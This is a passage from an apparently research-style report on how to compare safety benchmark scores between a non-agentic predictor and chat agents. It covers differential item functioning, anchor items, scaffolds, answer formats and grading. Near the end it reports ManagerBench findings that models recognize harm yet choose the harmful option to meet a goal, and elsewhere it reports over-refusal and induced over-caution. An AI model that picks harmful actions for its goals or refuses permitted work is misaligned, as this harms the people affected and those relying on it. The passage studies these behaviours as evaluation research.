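Psychometricians say such an item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, a real difference between the groups in θ. They also warn that an item with DIF is not necessarily unfair. Someone has to read the item and decide whether the extra difficulty is part of what the test should measure.

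In the example, the item is harder for predictors of every ability. DIF can also change the item's discrimination, a, which can make the item harder for good predictors but easier for poor ones. If the role-play left the difficulty, b, at 0 but lowered a from 1 to 0.5 for predictors, a good predictor (θ = 1) would pass 62% of the time instead of 73%, while a poor one (θ = −1) would pass 38% of the time instead of 27%.

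### A search for DIF in a safety benchmark

Researchers look for DIF by comparing systems from different groups that have about the same θ. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They sorted the models into three bands by their estimated general tendency to refuse harmful requests, then looked for items that OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 models passed at different rates within the same band.

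Stewart and colleagues found 13 items that showed differential item functioning (DIF). But HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. When they scored these three kinds of item separately and matched the models again, only one item still showed DIF. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorized in training. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ on the copyright items and make up the difference on the others, and some of the 13 items may have shown DIF for that reason.

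The drop from 13 to one does not prove this explanation. Stewart and colleagues point out that their narrower estimates come from the same items they were testing, so the estimates may have absorbed real differences between the developers.

The same paper shows that a large gap in scores does not imply DIF. Closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and open models passed 50.7%, but no item showed DIF between the two groups.

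The model in the previous section has a single θ, so it assumes that one ability drives most of the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) advises researchers to check this assumption before they use such a model. The check matters for predictors too. If a benchmark measures both recognition of harm and skill at role-play, its role-play items will show DIF against a predictor even if the evaluator has worded every statement perfectly.

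### Why the scores cannot separate a weaker system from a harder test

Stewart and colleagues could match models because the models had all answered the same prompts in the same form. To match a predictor with a chat agent, an evaluator needs θ for both, and has to estimate it from scores that may not mean the same thing for the two systems.

The formula contains only the difference θ − b. Adding 1 to a system's θ and 1 to the difficulty of every item it faces leaves every probability as it was. Here are three items whose difficulties for the chat agent are −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1:

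| Item | Chat agent, θ = 1 | Predictor, θ = 1, every item harder by 1 | Predictor, θ = 0, no item harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Medium | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 50% | 27% | 27% |

The last two columns are identical because an interface that makes every item harder by the same amount produces the same results as a less safe system. Adding more items would not distinguish the two. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. The data fit both explanations equally well, so the evaluator needs information from another source.

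We can still compare the relative difficulty of items across the two systems. Suppose a plain item and a role-play item are equally hard for the chat agent, which passes each 73% of the time, while the predictor passes the plain item 73% of the time and the role-play item 50%. Relative to the plain item, the role-play item is one unit harder for the predictor than for the chat agent, whatever the predictor's θ is.

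It still isn't clear which of the two items has shifted. The predictor may have θ = 1 and do worse because of the role-play, or it may have θ = 0 and the plain item, already worded as a statement, may be unusually easy for it. Wallin and Huang note that, for pairs of items in general, a difference shows that the pair works differently in the two groups but not which item is responsible.

### Anchor items

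One remedy is to find *anchor items*, which have the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups. If the evaluator knows that the plain item is an anchor with b = 0, the predictor's 73% on it means that θ is 1. The role-play item must then have a difficulty of 1 for the predictor, which resolves the ambiguity. When all discriminations are the same for both groups, one good anchor is enough in principle, but an evaluator would want many because a few passes and failures give only a rough estimate.

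All of this depends on the anchor being unaffected. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items work identically in two groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher chooses the last item as the anchor, the second group's average θ appears 0.8 higher than it is. The three sound items then seem 0.8 too hard for that group, and the faulty anchor seems to work identically in both. Every possible answer has the same probability as it would with a sound anchor, so the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data.

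*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students on a 13-item exam and finds that the choice of anchor strongly affects which items seem to have shifted. There is no obvious strategy for choosing an anchor, but the paper uses the one that minimizes the inequality among the items' shifts, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

For predictors and chat agents, the natural candidates for anchors are short factual statements with identical context, such as "the receiving address belongs to the company's auditor", because both systems can take them almost unchanged. But a predictor accepts only statements, while a chat agent mostly receives questions and requests. Statements may therefore be easier for the predictor, and if so, using them as anchors would make it look better at recognizing harm than it is.

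Researchers have also used data to choose the anchors for a safety benchmark. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave the same safety prompts to 61 model configurations in ten languages. They set aside prompts that nearly every model passed or failed, then chose as anchors the 40 whose parameters differed least between English and the other languages. They call the method a heuristic and allow the anchors to shift slightly instead of fixing the shift at zero.

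Their model would suit a comparison of interfaces with one change of word:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + t)]).

Here b is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and t is any further shift for this prompt in this language. (Zhang and colleagues use other letters for some of these.) The term δ is the change in one model's safety when the language changes. If we consider interfaces instead of languages, γ is the handicap that the evaluator would like to remove. But a predictor that takes only statements produces only one set of scores, which depends on the combined value θ + δ − γ, so the three terms cannot be estimated separately.

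Some methods need no named anchors. They choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In the five-item example, this gives the right answer because the median shift is zero. These methods work when most items are unaffected. That is a reasonable assumption for an exam with a few badly worded questions, but a change of interface alters every item.

### The same model through both interfaces

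The other remedy is to hold the system constant. The evaluator can give a chat agent the items as ordinary messages, then again as statements to which it must assign probabilities. Suppose the agent passes 73% of the messages and, under the threshold rule the evaluator applies to the predictor, 50% of the statements. Because the model is the same both times, the evaluator attributes the drop to the interface and calculates a shift of one unit. A predictor that also passes 50% of the statements would then have θ = 1, the same as the chat agent.

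Sühr and colleagues regard such experiments as an advantage of AI research over psychology. A researcher can reorder the answer options and observe the effect on the same model, whereas a person who takes a test twice may remember it.

The calculation assumes that the interface changed only the difficulty, but it may also have changed what the model can do. If asking for a bare number stops a chat agent from reasoning step by step, the agent may really be worse at recognizing harm in that format.

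The correction also assumes that the statement format lowers the predictor's and the chat agent's scores by the same amount. It probably doesn't, because a chat agent has had much less practice with bare statements than with conversation, while a predictor trains on statements. If the format lowers the chat agent's score by one unit and doesn't affect the predictor's, the correction gives the predictor a unit of safety that it does not have. A crossed design, which tests several models through several interfaces, can check part of this assumption.

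**PrismEval.** There is evidence that models differ in how much the form of a question affects them. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, introduces PrismEval. An ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) study compares groups of people, whereas PrismEval compares prompt configurations, which are combinations of choices such as the order and formatting of the answer options.

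The thesis applies the method to five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations. The models' answers come from *DOVE* (2025), a public collection of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. PrismEval first estimates the general effect of each prompt feature. It then identifies effects that these estimates don't explain, such as a task that becomes unusually hard under one combination of features.

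Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive to it than others. A few tasks also had shifts specific to them, which the thesis attributes to ambiguous wording. The thesis treats a prompt, unlike a grouping such as sex or nationality, as able to change a task's difficulty and the model's capability at the same time.

Five models are too few to show how sensitivity varies across language models in general. But these five responded differently to changes in prompting even though all of them are language models. A chat agent's loss from a much larger change, from conversation to bare statements, is therefore unlikely to be the right correction for a predictor.

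### What happens when a test changes language

There is no comparable study of predictors and chat agents. Studies of translated tests are a useful substitute, because translation also changes the form of an item while being meant to preserve its content. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 language models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. The study fitted item response models separately in each language and checked whether the items' parameters stayed the same across languages.

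Of the item parameters, difficulty was the most consistent across languages. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when the items have the same order in every language and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the mathematics problems, under the two-parameter model, it was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. The items that best separated strong from weak models in one language were often not the best at it in another. This is a failure of metric invariance, so even comparing improvements across languages would be doubtful.

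Dhar and colleagues then tested individual items for DIF against English. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had shifted significantly in difficulty. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, almost as much as the 23-point gap in the role-play example.

Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. If translation made every item harder by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The 48.3% and 31.8% are therefore the shares of items that shifted relative to the anchors, and do not measure how much harder a language is overall. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching models on ability across languages is "ill-defined" when the language itself affects how well they perform. Matching systems across interfaces has the same problem,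 because an interface can also affect performance.

The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and neither test was about safety. But turning a role-play into a statement changes much more than translating a mathematics problem, which keeps its numbers, question and answer. An evaluator should therefore expect many items to shift and should test for it.

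### The problem of having only one predictor

DIF methods compare groups of systems, but there may be only one finished predictor for some time. Stewart and colleagues excluded developers with fewer than eight models, and they describe that minimum as a practical choice, with no proof that eight is enough. With only one predictor, an evaluator cannot tell whether a feature is common to predictors in general or specific to that system.

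In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (June 2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared chatbots with people who had taken the same exams. They ran six chatbots 20 times each and treated the results as 120 "artificial students". One exam was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had taken. The two groups had similar overall success but did well on different questions. On one question, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. On another, the chatbots were right 24% of the time and the students 66%.

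The study shows that DIF methods can be applied to very different kinds of test-taker, but it also shows two of the difficulties. First, one standard method flagged 17 of the 22 questions and another flagged 10, and both matched chatbots with students by their scores on the remaining questions, many of which probably also worked differently for the two groups. Second, the 120 chatbot runs came from only six chatbots, each run 20 times. Repeated runs show how much one system's answers vary, but a predictor that always returns the same probability would give 20 identical results.

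Sühr and colleagues say it is an open problem in AI measurement whether a model counts as an individual or a population. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starts, and these would make a better group than repeated runs. But they would still share their data and training method, so the result would apply only to predictors trained that way.

A single predictor can still show whether one *kind* of item is a problem for it, because the evaluator can make up in items what is missing in systems. Suppose it passes 73 of 100 plain items and 50 of 100 role-play items, and chat agents find the two sets equally hard. If the items are independent, the standard error of the 23-point difference is

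√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A handicap that affects both sets equally would remain invisible. Checking for an unusual pattern of passes and failures, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did to detect artificial caution, would miss it as well: in the table of three items, the handicapped predictor has exactly the pattern of a normal but weaker system.

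Having no group also makes an individual score harder to interpret. Sočan shows that even under scalar invariance, two test-takers from different groups with the same score need not have the same expected θ. Part of any score is luck, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the score and the average for the test-taker's group. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the expected difference is

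κ(1 − ω),

where κ is the difference between the groups' average θ and ω is the share of the variation in scores that comes from θ. If predictors were on average one unit worse than chat agents and ω were 0.80, a predictor would have an expected θ 0.20 below that of a chat agent with the same score. With ω at 0.95 the difference would be 0.05. Nobody can estimate κ from one predictor, but a long and reliable benchmark makes it matter much less.

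### Is invariance too much to ask?

Hardly any test is exactly invariant, even across groups of people. *GYROval* uses an index of "emancipative values" that the political scientist Christian Welzel created for international surveys. According to an analysis by Sokolov that *GYROval* cites, the index is not invariant across countries. Welzel thinks strict invariance is too much to require when comparing cultures, but Meuleman and colleagues have argued against this view. Researchers would probably never compare a predictor with a chat agent if they had to prove that every item worked identically for both.

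A looser standard is *approximate invariance*, which accepts small shifts. Wallin and Huang describe a version in which the researcher assumes in advance that shifts cluster around zero, with a small spread. The results can depend on the spread the researcher chooses, so it makes sense to try several values.

Shifts on a few items matter less in a long test. If 10 of 100 items are role-plays and the predictor scores 23 points lower on each, its overall score falls by 2.3 points. That could reverse a ranking in which the systems are 2 points apart, but not one in which they are 15 points apart. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, but an interface that makes every item slightly harder lowers the overall score by the full amount.

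Another defence is that benchmarks need only rank systems. Sühr and colleagues accept that this often works. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add, however, that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Sorting the training text differently is central to the Scientist AI design, so the defence is weakest for this comparison.

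How much invariance an evaluator needs also depends on the purpose. A company choosing a system to check its uploads wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes on its own cases, in the form they will arrive in. If those cases include role-plays, a predictor that handles them badly is worse for that company, whatever its θ, so the company needs realistic items more than invariance. Someone who claims that LawZero's training method makes systems better at recognizing harm is making a claim about θ, and has to rule out the interface as the explanation for any difference in scores.

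An evaluator can rule out a handicap as the explanation for a result without a perfect test, by calculating how large the handicap would have to be to erase the result and judging whether that size is plausible. For scores of 73% and 50% on items with a = 1 and the same difficulty, the handicap would have to be one unit. In Dhar and colleagues' study, translation alone shifted the difficulty of individual items by an average of 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge. Those shifts went in both directions and would partly cancel in a total score, but they are large enough that a 23-point gap between a predictor and a chat agent would not, by itself, show which is better at recognizing harm.

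## Putting the question: answer format, prompts and elicitation effort

An evaluator who gives one benchmark to both a predictor and a chat agent must change the form of the answer, the instructions and the amount of help each system gets, whereas translating a test changes only its language. These choices are part of *elicitation*, which is everything an evaluator does to get an answer from a system: the prompt, worked examples, tools, number of attempts and settings. The evidence so far on how these choices affect results comes from chat agents, and some of the effects are larger than the differences between competing systems.

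### The same items in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether a safety score for a bare model still holds once the model runs inside a scaffold. The study put 2,617 items to six chat models from February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The items came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of opinion questions that test sycophancy, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Each model took the items in four setups:

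- **Direct call.** The model receives the item and answers it.
- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools (a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad), for up to five rounds.
- **Critic.** A second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the item into smaller questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

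Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 answers after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Direct calls produced a safe answer 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1%, the critic 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%. Under the registered plan, differences within 2 points counted as too small to matter. On average, only map-reduce lowered safety by more than that. Its score fell 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items.

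The averages hide a lot. These are the changes from the direct call on each benchmark, rounded to whole points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

Even the zero for sycophancy under map-reduce is misleading, because the models moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic answer to 49.0% of items in direct calls and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. An evaluator who used only map-reduce would have found the two models almost level, although they were 38 points apart in direct calls.

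One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3. The scaffolds were also simple default versions, so a commercial product might lose fewer or more points.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most items were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold dropped the choices partway through. For example, a BBQ item about two people has the options "Robert", "Margaret" and "not answerable", and the passage doesn't give enough information to choose between the two people.

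1. The first call receives the whole item, including the options, and writes up to three smaller questions.
2. Each smaller question goes to a separate call, known as a worker, which sees neither the original item nor, in most cases, the options. A worker that has to say which person was at fault may simply name one, since nothing in its prompt offers "not answerable" as a choice.
3. The final call receives the original item and its options again, together with the workers' answers, and chooses a letter. By then it may have a confident wrong answer in front of it.

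Gringras recorded 723 calls from map-reduce runs to see where the options went. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 first calls and 75 of the 150 final calls, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. (Some of the items had no options to begin with.)

To find out how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers in direct calls and 157 under map-reduce, and with the options restored it gave 186. The share of the loss that it recovered was therefore

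(186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 29 / 32 ≈ 91%.

DeepSeek recovered 66% of the loss, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none, so the missing options explain much of the loss for the first three models. These figures slightly overstate the options' role, because the new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account. The experiment left out the other two benchmarks, so it can't show how much of the overall 7.3-point loss was due to format and how much to poorer reasoning.

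A predictor's scaffold could make the same mistake. The Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no record of earlier queries, so it can't use anything from them that the scaffold leaves out of the current context. If a scaffold splits the customer-data case into one statement about who owns the receiving address and another about what the file contains, but omits the company's definition of harm, the Predictor has to judge the upload without that definition. An evaluator should log the exact input of every call and check that it includes the definition.

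### The same questions with and without options

The map-reduce result led Gringras to test answer format by itself. The new experiment gave five of the six models 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Each model answered both versions once in a direct call and once through a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers, for a total of 4,400 answers. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it.

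| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scaffold made almost no difference this time. Both setups scored 772 out of 1,100 on multiple choice, and they scored 843 and 837 on open answers.

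It makes sense that options help on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, because a model can recognize an answer it couldn't have produced or rule out the wrong ones. But three of the 50 open questions were faulty because they still referred to options that the model could no longer see. Excluding those questions shrinks the gap in direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0. The opposite result on sycophancy may arise because the multiple-choice version shows the model the flattering answer as an option. Gringras suggests this explanation but did not test it.

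The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open answers. Mistral also overtook DeepSeek. Each of the leads between GPT-5.2 and Opus is 15 points, so the swing is 30. If we treat the 70 items as the sample and the four scores as independent, the standard error of that swing is

√((0.571 × 0.429 + 0.421 × 0.579 + 0.600 × 0.400 + 0.750 × 0.250) / 70) ≈ 0.114,

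or about 11 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, the grading also differed between the two formats, as a program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open answers. Part of the 19.6 points may be due to leniency by the judge. Equal leniency on every benchmark should also have raised the MMLU scores, which fell, but the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on sycophancy alone. Leniency is a less convincing explanation for the change of leader, because the judge would have had to favour Opus over GPT-5.2. Having people regrade the answers blind would help show whether the judge was lenient.

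A predictor can take neither version as it stands. The evaluator has to turn each option into a statement, and must then decide whether to tell the predictor about the other options. Suppose the question is who owns the receiving address, and the options are the auditor, a data thief, a cloud supplier and a former employee. With a separate query for each, the predictor might return 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, leaving 0.50 for owners who are not on the list. If the context adds that exactly one of the four options is correct, a consistent predictor should give the auditor

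0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.60.

The extra confidence comes from the test's design, not from any fact about the address. A chat agent shown four options gets this information automatically. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should either add the list of options to the predictor's context or remove it from the chat agent's prompt.

### Reading the answers

Free-text answers need a grader even when there is no multiple-choice version. For XSTest and OR-Bench, Gringras used Gemini 3 Flash to decide whether each answer was a refusal. An earlier version of the paper departed from the registered plan by using a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly over 11,622 answers, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

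Four of the paper's five exploratory findings would have been different with the keyword program:

- It showed a 28.6-point collapse in one measure of agreement, while the judge showed no change.
- It showed DeepSeek softening by 14.2 points on borderline questions, while the judge showed a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction.
- It counted information leaks in 39.3% of a sample of sub-calls, and the judge counted them in 4.4%.
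- It sorted the models into three distinct types of safety behaviour. With the judge, that distinction held for clear-cut questions but not for borderline ones.

The finding that held under both scoring methods was that over-refusal fell under map-reduce, by 15.3 points with keyword scoring and 13.7 with the judge. Long answers cause some of the keyword scoring errors, because a model in a scaffold often reasons at length about a request and a keyword program can mistake that reasoning for partial compliance.

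Reading a letter from a multiple-choice answer is easier, but it can still go wrong. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras's program accepted any single capital letter as the answer, so it read "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. The gap between two products was 48 points with this bug and 15 points after Gringras fixed it. Unreadable answers also affect scores, because the main analysis counted them as unsafe. Under map-reduce, the unreadable share of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers rose from 0.3% to 5.7%. Its score fell by 14.7 points with those answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 without them.

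A predictor returns a number, so these errors can't affect it, and its output is easier to grade. But if a judge model grades the chat agent's replies and a simple formula grades the predictor's numbers, a difference in scores may come from the graders, as it may in the format experiment. One precaution is to ask the chat agent for a number as well, on at least some items, and compare the results.

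### Instructions and worked examples

The instructions in a prompt can matter more than the number of steps in the scaffold. In a further experiment, Gringras gave six models 300 BBQ items and 300 TruthfulQA items through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in the strength of the instruction to check the answer for bias or for common misconceptions. With the strongest bias check, BBQ accuracy fell for every model, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral). With the mildest instructions, it changed by less than 4 points. The strongest misconception check raised TruthfulQA scores for every model, by up to 18.7 points. These results are descriptive and lack the significance tests that Gringras had planned.

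Much of the loss on BBQ came from items where the passage contains the answer. The share of "unknown" answers on those items rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had become more cautious and less accurate, but an evaluator could easily have mistaken this for an improvement if the benchmark had contained only ambiguous items.

Instructions like these should not work on the Scientist AI's Predictor, which accepts only statements. It would treat the words "check carefully for bias" in its context as, at most, evidence about whoever wrote them. An evaluator therefore can't adjust the predictor's caution through a prompt, as they can with a chat agent. The nearest equivalent is the threshold for blocking an action, which the evaluator applies after the predictor has answered.

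Worked examples are another problem. Evaluators often include a few in a prompt to show a chat agent what a good answer looks like, but a predictor treats them as evidence about the world. Suppose 1% of a company's uploads are harmful, and the facts of a new case are five times as likely for a harmful upload as for a harmless one. The odds of harm are 5 × (0.01 / 0.99), or a probability of about 5%. If the evaluator adds ten worked examples, five of them harmful to keep the set balanced, a predictor that takes these as typical of the company's uploads will start from 50% and arrive at about 83%. A chat agent may make the same mistake, but it can also follow an instruction to use the examples only as a guide to format. For a predictor, the evaluator has to either state in the context how the examples were chosen or leave them out.

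### Effort and settings on ARC-AGI-3

The recent dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the settings around a model. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It measures reasoning ability, not safety, but safety comparisons raise the same question of fairness. *Results*, the table from ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100% on 17 November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

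OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the deleted messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

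For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
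| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of effort level could change the score by 45 points in the standard setup but hardly mattered in the adapted one. An evaluator who had studied effort in only one setup would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The figures also show why it is hard to equalize effort by giving every system the same budget. The standard runs cost about $26,000 to $50,000 each, and the adapted runs about $17,000 to $23,500. A limit of $20,000 per run would have allowed four of the adapted runs and none of the standard ones, even though the model was the same.

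### Three rules of fairness

An evaluator could give every system identical prompts, get the best performance out of each one, or test each as people will actually use it. These rules can produce different rankings, and none of them transfers easily to a system that can't follow instructions. Applied to the customer-data upload, they would work roughly as follows:

| Rule | Chat agent | Predictor |
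|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Receives the facts and a statement about harm, and must return a probability | Receives exactly the same |
| Each at its best | Receives the most effective prompt, with time to reason | Receives the clearest statement, with time to compute |
| Each as deployed | Receives whatever the company's software sends, with its usual tools | Receives whatever the company's software sends, with its guardrail and threshold |

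### Identical prompts

The main argument for this rule is that the evaluator can't favour one system by working harder on its prompt. The rule also makes the test easy for others to repeat. ARC Prize similarly defends its standard setup as a minimal interface that favours no provider and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

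Identical treatment may suit one system much better than another. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a setup that discards this reasoning particularly handicaps them. The Decoder also notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models, which lacked features that the connection to Claude already had. If so, the setup was not identical.

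The objection is much stronger when one of the systems is a predictor. The only prompt both systems can take is a statement to be answered with a probability, which is the predictor's normal task. The rule would therefore favor the predictor while appearing neutral.

It is more reasonable to keep the content identical and let the form vary. Both systems would get the same facts, definition of harm and, if there is one, list of options. This is less simple, because somebody has to judge whether a question and a statement have the same content, but readers can check that judgment if the evaluator publishes both versions.

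### Each system at its best

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is an older precedent for adjusting the form of a question to the system. It sets out a standard for testing language models, including small *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Larger models can answer a multiple-choice question by giving a letter. Smaller base models often can't, so a low score may only show that they can't use the format. The standard therefore allows a second form, in which the evaluator scores each possible answer separately as a continuation of the question (a later section explains how to read answers from token probabilities).

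*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on a family of open language models, applies the standard to ten multiple-choice tasks, testing each model in both forms and keeping the better result. Like a small base model, a predictor may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to take the question in its usual form. Letting it judge each option as a statement is a natural extension of the rule.

The rule also suits dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants help with a toxin will try many prompts, so one plain attempt is not very informative. Gringras notes that Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities includes scaffolds, tools and further training in tests of what a model can do.

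For other safety properties, the "best" prompt could mean the one that makes a chat agent refuse most often, the one that makes it most accurate or, for an attacker, the one that makes it most harmful. For recognition of harm, it makes sense to judge prompts by accuracy on both harmful and harmless cases. If only harmful cases counted, the evaluator could improve the chat agent's score just by telling it to call everything unsafe.

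There is also a statistical problem with keeping the best result. Suppose a system's true score is 70% in every format and the test has 100 items. The standard deviation of one result is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The better of two independent results will average about 72.6%, and the best of ten about 77%, without any real improvement. (Results on the same items tend to vary together, so the actual gain would be smaller.) A chat agent offers many more prompts to try than a predictor does, so it would benefit more from the search. The solution is to choose the prompts on one set of items and report the score on another.

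Evaluators still have to decide how much effort counts as equal. A chat agent can reason for longer, use tools or answer several times. The Scientist AI's Predictor can answer in one quick pass or take longer by using the Explainer. A comparison would be unfair if one system made a quick pass while the other worked at maximum effort. Equal spending does not solve the problem either, as the ARC-AGI-3 costs show. Testing each system at several levels of effort and plotting its score against its cost would be more informative. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the evaluator has not yet found the system's best score.

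### Each system as deployed

OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. This is the most useful rule for customers, who will never use a bare model in a neutral setup. It also fits Gringras's conclusion that evaluators have to test each combination of model and scaffold, because results from one combination do not reliably carry over to another.

But a score under this rule measures the model together with the company's prompt, search tools and filters. If a chat agent does better than a predictor, any of these could be the reason, so the result is poor evidence about LawZero's training method. The score also goes out of date when the company changes any of them. And a developer who recommends settings for its own product has an interest in the outcome, although in this case ARC Prize found a large improvement when it ran an adapted setup itself.

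Publishing results under more than one rule avoids some of these problems. Since September 2026, ARC Prize has committed to reporting results from both the standard and the adapted setups, clearly labeled. An evaluator comparing a predictor with a chat agent could report one comparison using identical content and another using the complete products.

In deployment, a predictor's inability to follow instructions may matter very little, because no employee would need to type a request. The company's software would collect the facts about each upload, write the statement, send it to the predictor and apply the threshold. But there is no finished predictor product, so an evaluator would have to write this software for the test, and the software's faults would count against the predictor. For example, if the software omits that the address belongs to the auditor, the predictor may block a legitimate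 upload, while a chat agent with access to the company's records could have looked up the owner.

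## Judging an action and choosing one

A predictor can estimate whether uploading customer records will do harm, but it can't upload them. A chat agent with the right tools can do both. A benchmark that tests only judgments about harm therefore covers the predictor's whole job but only part of the agent's. The agent's score is good evidence about its behaviour only if its actions match its judgments.

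Often they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this "knowing-doing gap" widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

### Recognizing harm and choosing it anyway

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave language models business decisions with two options. One option met the model's goal but harmed people, and the other avoided the harm but fell short of the goal. People and the models also rated which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant that the option that met the goal was much worse and 4 was neutral. People's ratings averaged 2.14, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, so the models recognized the harm.

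The models' choices did not follow from these ratings. Qwen-3-8B gave the harm the highest severity ratings but chose the harmless option in only 7% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest ratings and chose the harmless option in 96%. These are 2025 models, and the forced choice did not allow a third solution.

### One changed fact, three interfaces

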